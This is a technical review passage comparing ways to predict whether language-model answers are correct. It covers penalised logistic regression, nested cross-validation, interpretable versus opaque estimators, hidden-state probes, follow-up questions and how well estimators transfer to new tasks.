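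### What penalties and feature selection can repair

A penalty counteracts the inflation by pulling the weights back towards zero. In the simplest case, linear regression on uncorrelated, standardised features, the effect on an unpenalised weight w is

- L1: reduce |w| by λ, or set it to 0 if it is smaller than λ
- L2: divide w by 1 + λ

The table applies both to three made-up weights.

| Unpenalised | L1 with λ = 0.2 | L2 with λ = 0.5 |
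|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |

Both penalties change what a reader can conclude from the weights. The first weight is originally 2.7 times the second. L2 preserves that ratio, but L1 increases it to 6, which can make the leading features look more dominant than they are. A penalised weight also usually understates how much the log-odds of correctness change with the feature, so its odds ratio is too close to 1. And a feature can have a smaller weight in one estimator than in another just because the first used a stronger penalty.

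Refitting the selected features without a penalty removes the shrinkage but introduces a different bias. A feature is more likely to be selected if it happened to look stronger in that sample, so its refitted weight will tend to be too large. Selecting the features on one part of the data and estimating their weights on another avoids this bias, but leaves fewer cases for each step.

Choosing features before fitting, as Ha and Vo did with their 300 hidden-state values, reduces the number of weights to estimate, but the choice itself can overfit. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 labelled answers and 4,096 features of pure noise, keeps the 300 features most correlated with the labels, and adds them up, giving each the sign of its correlation. The sum will correlate at about 0.77 with those 1,000 labels and not at all with the labels of new answers. If the researcher selects the features before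 dividing the data for cross-validation, the false correlation will also appear in every test fold.

Nested cross-validation prevents this by keeping each test fold out of every decision that uses labels:

- Set one fold aside for testing.
- Use only the remaining data to select features and choose the penalty strength, with a second round of cross-validation inside it.
- Fit the estimator on the remaining data and score it once on the test fold.
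- Repeat for every fold and average the scores.

This would have removed the bias in the Salesforce results that came from choosing the penalty strength on the same folds used for scoring. It corrects the evaluation but doesn't improve the estimator or make up for a lack of data. A GAIA test fold has only 33 runs, about 12 of them successful, so the score from any one fold will still be very uncertain.

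## Interpretable estimators compared with opaque ones

Penalties and feature selection can stop a logistic regression from fitting noise, but they can't supply information that its features lack. An opaque estimator may have that information, or it may combine the same features more flexibly. Researchers disagree about how often either advantage leads to better predictions.

### The case for readable models and the reply

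Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that doesn't exist. When the data consist of meaningful features, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. In one of Rudin's examples, a short list of if-then rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted whether defendants in Florida would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that can draw on more than 130 pieces of information.

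Rudin also objects to explaining an opaque model after it has been built. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. Suppose an opaque estimator lowers its confidence in long answers about medicine and raises it in long answers about history. A linear explanation fitted to all the answers could show no effect of length, which would be wrong for both subjects.

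But the first argument depends on having meaningful features that capture most of what matters. A short table can hold a person's criminal record, but not everything relevant about a language model's answer. If a model repeats a popular misconception in all twenty samples, every measure of agreement will be high. An estimator that uses the text might detect the misconception, and one that uses the model's hidden state might detect it too, if that state differs from the model's state when it gives a well-founded answer.

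Information theory makes this reply exact. Let Y be correctness, X the named features and S the hidden state. The most that S can reduce the expected log loss of an ideal predictor is

I(Y; S | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, S)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about Y. Suppose that 80% of the answers with perfect agreement are correct, and that the hidden state divides them into two equal groups, 95% and 65% correct. The best possible log loss for these answers then falls from 0.50 to 0.42.

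This quantity is never negative, but how much an actual estimator benefits depends on how much of the additional information it can learn from a limited number of labels and how much of that information still applies when the task changes.

### Opaque rules, opaque inputs and the cases in between

Rival estimators differ in which part a person can't read:

| Opaque part | Inputs | Combining rule |
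|---|---|---|
| Rule | Named features | Random forest, boosted trees or neural network |
| Inputs | Hidden states | Often logistic regression |
| Both | Full text of question and answer | Fine-tuned language model |

A boosted-tree model, such as one built with the XGBoost software, adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A hidden-state probe often has a readable formula, but the hidden-state values it takes as inputs have no names.

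Two systems illustrate the last row. APRICOT, from *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024), fine-tunes a small language model to predict confidence from the text of the question and answer, using success rates on groups of similar questions as training targets. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a larger model on records of past answers from several language models. Xiao and colleagues found that a language model generally predicts the correctness of its own answers no better than an unrelated model does. This suggests that much of the useful information is in the text and the record of past answers, and that an estimator doesn't always need the answering model's hidden states.

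Additive models fall between logistic regression and opaque rules. They replace each weighted feature with a function of that feature:

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that uses boosting to learn a function of each feature, and a person can plot each function. The curve for overlap in wording might rise until overlap reaches 0.9 and then fall, because answers that match word for word sometimes come from a memorised mistake. Logistic regression could only fit a straight line through that pattern. An explainable boosting machine can also include a function of two features, such as overlap and the number of meanings, which a person can plot as a coloured grid.

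Feature-Gaps, by Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2026), makes the inputs more readable instead. Designed for questions that come with a passage, it extracts three named concepts from the hidden states: whether the model relies on the passage, understands it, and is being honest. To measure honesty, it runs the same answer through the model after instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, and compares the hidden states. A small set of labelled answers determines how to combine the three measurements. The formula is short, but each input is only as meaningful as the contrast used to extract it. For example, the honesty measurement may partly reflect a difference in tone between the two instructions.

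### Opaque rules add little to named features

The cleanest way to test a combining rule is to keep the features the same and change only the rule. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) did this in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*. After each answer, they asked the language model roughly 50 questions, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", and recorded the probability that its next token was "yes". They used these probabilities as features, along with the model's confidence before and after seeing its answer and, for questions with a fixed set of options, the probabilities of those options.

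They fitted two classifiers to these features, a linear one and a neural network with five hidden layers of eight units each. Across seven datasets and two sizes of Llama 3, the network had the higher AUROC in 9 of 14 cases, but its average advantage was only 0.003. Its largest advantage was 0.029, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages.

Random forests had a similarly small advantage in the studies by Mbacke and colleagues and by Bhattacharjya and colleagues, where logistic regression usually scored within about 0.03 of the forest.

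Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce compared their logistic model with XGBoost and two neural networks that process a run step by step, an LSTM and a Transformer, using 100 to 400 cases. Samples this small strongly favour the logistic model, which has only 49 weights. Even a small LSTM with four inputs per step and 32 internal units has about 4,700. Such a test can show which method works best with few labels, but not which would work best with a hundred thousand labelled runs.

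Flexible models are more useful when the inputs are few and weak. Srey and colleagues compared linear probes on Qwen3-8B with two kinds of neural network. The networks improved some estimators based on one or a few numbers, probably because the relationship between a single number and correctness is often curved. They helped little when the inputs were whole hidden states, and they generally did worse than linear probes on new tasks. An additive model could learn the same curves and keep them visible, so it would be worth testing next on small sets of features.

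### Follow-up questions against hidden states

Sam and colleagues also compared their follow-up questions with a linear probe on the last token's hidden state. The table gives AUROCs for three sizes of Llama 3 on open-ended questions. The middle column shows results using only the model's confidence after seeing its own answer, measured as the probability of "yes" to one question.

| Dataset and model | Hidden-state probe | One confidence question | About 50 follow-up questions |
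|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 3B | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Natural Questions, 8B | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions, 70B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| SQuAD, 3B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| SQuAD, 8B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| SQuAD, 70B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The probes look weak, so these results may overstate how easily an estimator without access to the model's internals can beat one that has it. Ha and Vo reached about 0.80 on SQuAD using the hidden states of the older Llama 2 7B, though with different labels. The labels may also have helped the follow-up questions, because an answer on SQuAD counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, and the questions may partly have detected answers in the wrong form.

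The advantage was also much smaller with other models or datasets. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the follow-up questions had AUROCs of only 0.68 to 0.71 on the same two datasets, and a score from repeated sampling did better in three of the four cases. With Llama 3, the follow-up questions beat the hidden-state probe in 6 of 15 comparisons on five datasets with fixed answer options.

The probes outperformed the follow-up questions most on a hate-speech dataset, where the probes scored 0.96 to 1.00 and the follow-up questions scored 0.79 to 0.86. A probe can do well on a classification task by solving the task itself. For example, if a language model labels nearly every comment as harmless, its mistakes are the hateful comments, and a probe that recognises hate speech will predict those mistakes almost perfectly. This is useful for catching errors, but it wouldn't help with other kinds of question.

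The follow-up questions are also harder to interpret than their plain English suggests, and an estimator that uses them may not explain its confidence. GPT-4 wrote 40 of them, including "Are your responses free from bias?", which has no obvious connection to whether a trivia answer is right. When Sam and colleagues replaced the questions with unrelated sentences, the responses still helped predict correctness, though generally less well. The probability of "yes" therefore helps predict correctness partly for reasons that don't depend on what the question means. The researchers treat these features as abstract inputs, not as explanations.

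### The price of giving each question a meaning

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (June 2026) measures more directly how much using readable questions reduces performance. For each case, the researchers asked a language model either ten narrower questions with named purposes or ten paraphrases of the original question. Both versions used ten calls and a logistic regression. The named questions covered things like overlapping wording or explicit support in a passage, and the researchers wrote a separate set for each dataset.

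The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over seven to nine language models. As before, these regressions predict the right label. Guessing would score about 0.62 to 0.66. PubMedQA has yes-or-no questions about medical research.

| Dataset | Stated confidence, one call | Ten named questions | Ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.930 | 0.857 | 0.928 |
| MNLI | 0.917 | 0.912 | 0.945 |
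| PubMedQA | 0.910 | 0.835 | 0.890 |

Paraphrases did better than named questions for 20 of the 25 combinations of model and dataset and worse for four. Named questions scored 0.03 to 0.07 lower on average, and a few severe failures caused most of the loss on two datasets. For GPT-4.1-mini on PubMedQA, the named questions scored 0.667, hardly better than guessing, while the paraphrases scored 0.960. A paraphrase always asks for what the estimator needs to predict, whereas a narrower question may be irrelevant or the model may answer it badly.

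Neither regression clearly improved on stated confidence, which takes a single call. Stated confidence beat the regression on named questions on average on all three datasets, and the regression on paraphrases on two. The regressions do allow finer thresholds. Stated confidence took a median of only six usable values, because models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so someone who wanted to accept exactly the most confident 70% of cases usually couldn't. The regression on named questions gave a median of 228 values, although finer thresholds are only useful if the cases are ranked well.

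### Hidden states of coding agents

For agents, Mammen and colleagues (September 2026) ran a well-controlled test of readable against opaque inputs. They compared three logistic regressions on the same runs, with the same division into training and test data and with penalties chosen by nested cross-validation. The inputs were:

- the 48 Salesforce features, computed from token probabilities;
- 28 named features describing how the hidden state moves during a run, such as how directly it travels from its first position to its last;
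- the hidden state at the end of each action, averaged over the run and reduced to 64 numbers that keep as much of its variation as possible.

The agents attempted Bash, SQL and Python tasks. Their success was checked by running their code or queries, which avoided the mistakes an AI judge could make. The agents used fairly small language models from 2023 and 2024, in the Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families.

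| Model and task | Salesforce features | Named hidden-state features | Hidden state itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
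| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |
| Average | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.761 |

The hidden state had a higher AUROC than the Salesforce features in eight of the nine settings. The exception, DeepSeek on Bash, may be due to chance, since only about 45 of the 200 runs succeeded, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.05. All three estimators are logistic regressions, so the average gain of 0.064 comes from the inputs and how the researchers prepared them, not from a more flexible classifier.

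The features in the middle column are computed from the same internal activations but include only named quantities. On average, they did no better than token probabilities. The useful information was evidently in which state the model was in, and measuring only how far and how directly that state moved discarded it.

Some of that information may concern the task rather than the quality of the run. A hidden state reflects the topic of a question, so a probe can learn that an agent usually fails with certain databases or commands. The SQL questions share a limited number of databases. Mammen and colleagues balanced successes and failures across the parts of the data, but they don't report keeping all the questions about one database in the same part. Recognising a familiar database is legitimate if an agent will keep working with it. They could measure how much of the gain depends on such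 recognition by keeping each database entirely in either the training or the test data.

### Estimators that read the text

There is less direct evidence on fully opaque estimators. APRICOT did poorly in the August 2026 tests by Mbacke and colleagues, but they didn't tune it, whereas they chose the penalty for their own logistic regression by cross-validation. When fine-tuning a language model, a bad choice of settings such as the learning rate or the number of passes over the data can ruin the result. The comparison shows that their classifier is easier to get working, which is an advantage for a small team, but it isn't good evidence that reading the text is less informative than using a list of features.

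A fairer test would give each method the same labels and tuning effort, and repeat the comparison with more data. A text-based estimator has far more to learn than a regression on a few scores, so it might perform worse than the regression with 500 labels but outperform it with 50,000.

### When the task changes

All the hidden-state results so far come from probes trained and tested on the same kind of task. Srey and colleagues (June 2026) ran tests of this kind on five language models and seven datasets. Probes on whole hidden states had average AUROCs of about 0.82 to 0.83, while Internal Variance, a probe on just three numbers, averaged 0.76. Two of those numbers measure how much the hidden state differs between layers, and the third is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities.

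They then trained probes for Qwen3-8B on one dataset and tested them on another. The table separates transfers within one format, such as from one set of short-answer questions to another, from transfers between formats, such as from short answers to multiple choice. The lookback ratio measures how much each attention head attends to the prompt compared with the model's own earlier words.

| Inputs | New dataset, same format | New dataset, different format |
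|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal Variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |

Hidden states did slightly better than Internal Variance within one format, but worse by more than 0.10 between formats. Sam and colleagues found an even sharper drop with Llama 3 70B. When they trained a hidden-state probe on SQuAD and tested it on Natural Questions, its AUROC was 0.49, while the follow-up questions still reached 0.90. When they trained on Natural Questions and tested on SQuAD, the follow-up questions reached 0.79, but the single confidence question, which needs no training, reached 0.78.

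Having few inputs is more likely than readability to explain why an estimator transfers, since three weights can fit few patterns peculiar to one dataset. Readability doesn't seem to be the reason, because the lookback ratio has a clear definition yet did worst when moved between formats. Internal Variance did best, although few people could say what the spread of a hidden state across layers means.

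Using few inputs doesn't guarantee that an estimator will transfer well, however. A logistic regression on one number mainly learns whether high values indicate correct or incorrect answers, and that relationship can reverse on new data. On Qwen3-8B, entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.39 on new datasets in the same format and 0.42 in a different format. Both are below 0.5, so the learned direction was often wrong. When Srey and colleagues repeated the transfers on Gemma 3 12B, compact features again transferred better overall, but the ranking of individual features changed considerably.

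### Probes against plain token probability

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (April 2026) raises the question of whether probes are worth training at all if the task may change. The researchers trained more than 2,000 probes on data that became less and less like the test data. They measured ranking with the prediction-rejection ratio,

PRR = (A − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

where A is the area under the curve of answer quality as the least confident answers are rejected. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.

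The table shows their strongest simple probe, a small neural network that reads hidden states from a middle layer. The last row uses the probability that the language model assigned to its whole answer, which requires no additional training. The language models are Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

| Training data | Short answers, Llama | Short answers, Gemma | Long answers, Llama | Long answers, Gemma |
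|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Several others, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several others, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One other, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| None (answer probability) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

On short answers, the untrained score beat the probe once the probe was trained on other datasets. Only one method tested under this change did better than answer probability, in one setting (0.59 against 0.57). That method combined a probe with answer probability. On long answers, every method, including the untrained score, was close to chance.

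Linear probes still worked when the researchers trained them separately on each dataset, so the hidden states still contained the information needed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The probes failed because the direction that separated the two changed between datasets. A weight learned on trivia questions may therefore be useless for summaries, even when the model's activations contain what the estimator needs.

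Two details make the comparison less one-sided. First, the labels came from the text-comparison model AlignScore. When an AI judge evaluated the answers to short questions instead, the Llama probe lost less performance, falling from 0.68 to 0.48 after training on several datasets with a different task. Second, answer probability may have benefited from the length bias that Santilli and colleagues described. Srey and colleagues averaged over tokens, which removes most of this effect, and their version had an AUROC of only about 0.57.

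*No answer needed* describes a counterexample, linear probes that read a model's activations after the question but before the first word of the answer. The researchers trained the probes on trivia questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on various other knowledge datasets, where they outperformed stated confidence and other scores that don't need access to the model's internals. Because all of these datasets test knowledge, moving between them may be a smaller change than moving from trivia to summaries.

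To limit the drop in performance on unfamiliar data, the April study proposes measuring how far each new answer's hidden state lies from the training data and relying more on answer probability as the distance grows. On short answers from Llama, this method scored 0.66 on familiar data and never fell below 0.57, the score of answer probability alone. It didn't help on long answers, where answer probability was no better than chance.

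### Named directions without labels

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) address the problem of changing directions by deriving the directions from words instead of learning them from correctness labels. They start with published lists of words that express uncertainty and certainty, and sort the words into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each category, they find the directions in the hidden state that make the model more likely to produce those words, then subtract the average certainty direction from the average uncertainty direction.

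The method measures how strongly the hidden state points towards the four resulting directions once the model has finished reasoning. It then multiplies this alignment by the average entropy of the next-token probabilities:

score = alignment × average entropy

By definition, alignment ranges from about 0.63, when the state points away from all four categories equally, to 2.63, when it points towards all four equally, so it can change the score by a factor of about four at most. The score multiplies two numbers, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms with equal weight, much like the equal-weight formulas that Dawes studied. Like other ranking scores, it would still need some labelled answers for calibration.

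Braun and colleagues tested the score in October 2026 on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small, using four sets of questions on general knowledge, mathematics and graduate-level subjects. Wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning, so they also calculated the AUROC among responses of similar length. The table shows averages across the three models.

| Estimator | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
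|---|---|---|
| Length of response | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Average entropy | 0.673 | 0.658 |
| Feature-Gaps, honesty only | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| U-Space score | 0.711 | 0.692 |

Without the correction, counting tokens did as well as Feature-Gaps, which used 256 labelled responses for fitting and another 256 for choosing its settings. U-Space had a small lead that grew after the correction. It also did better than entropy alone, which shows that the hidden-state directions helped. The Feature-Gaps result is weak evidence about the full method, because these questions came without passages and only one of its three concepts applied.

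Braun and colleagues also report that the score transfers more reliably than estimators trained on correctness labels. This is plausible because the score wasn't fitted to a particular dataset. For each token, the method shows which of the four categories the hidden state is closest to, although the final score discards the categories. When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction of one category, the model became more hesitant even about simple questions. The closest category describes the model's state at that token, so finding "conflicting evidence" there doesn't establish that conflicting evidence made the answer wrong.

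### When readability costs accuracy

With the same named features, a readable rule performs almost as well as an opaque one, which supports Rudin. The loss in performance comes from restricting the inputs to those features, and it is clearest when a team has access to hidden states and labels from the task it cares about, and expects that task to stay the same. In Mammen and colleagues' tests, the readable estimator ranked a failed run above a successful one in about 30% of comparisons, and the hidden-state probe did so in about 24%. A hospital that checks thousands of answers a day might reasonably accept a less readable estimator for that improvement.

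An interpretable estimator's disadvantage against a probe can disappear or reverse when the task changes, because the additional patterns that the probe learned may no longer hold. Companies that use a language model through an interface that hides its internals can't use a probe at all. Their opaque alternative is an estimator that reads the text, and the evidence on such estimators is too weak to tell what these companies would gain from one.

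A team can measure how much performance it would lose by using an interpretable estimator if it fits both kinds to the same labels and compares them on the same new answers. The test set needs to be fairly large. If 70% of answers are correct and the AUROC is about 0.75, its standard error is about 0.05 with 100 test answers and 0.016 with 1,000, so a team using only 100 could easily miss a real difference of 0.06. The test set should also include a task that neither estimator has seen, since a probe that does better on familiar questions may do worse on unfamiliar ones.
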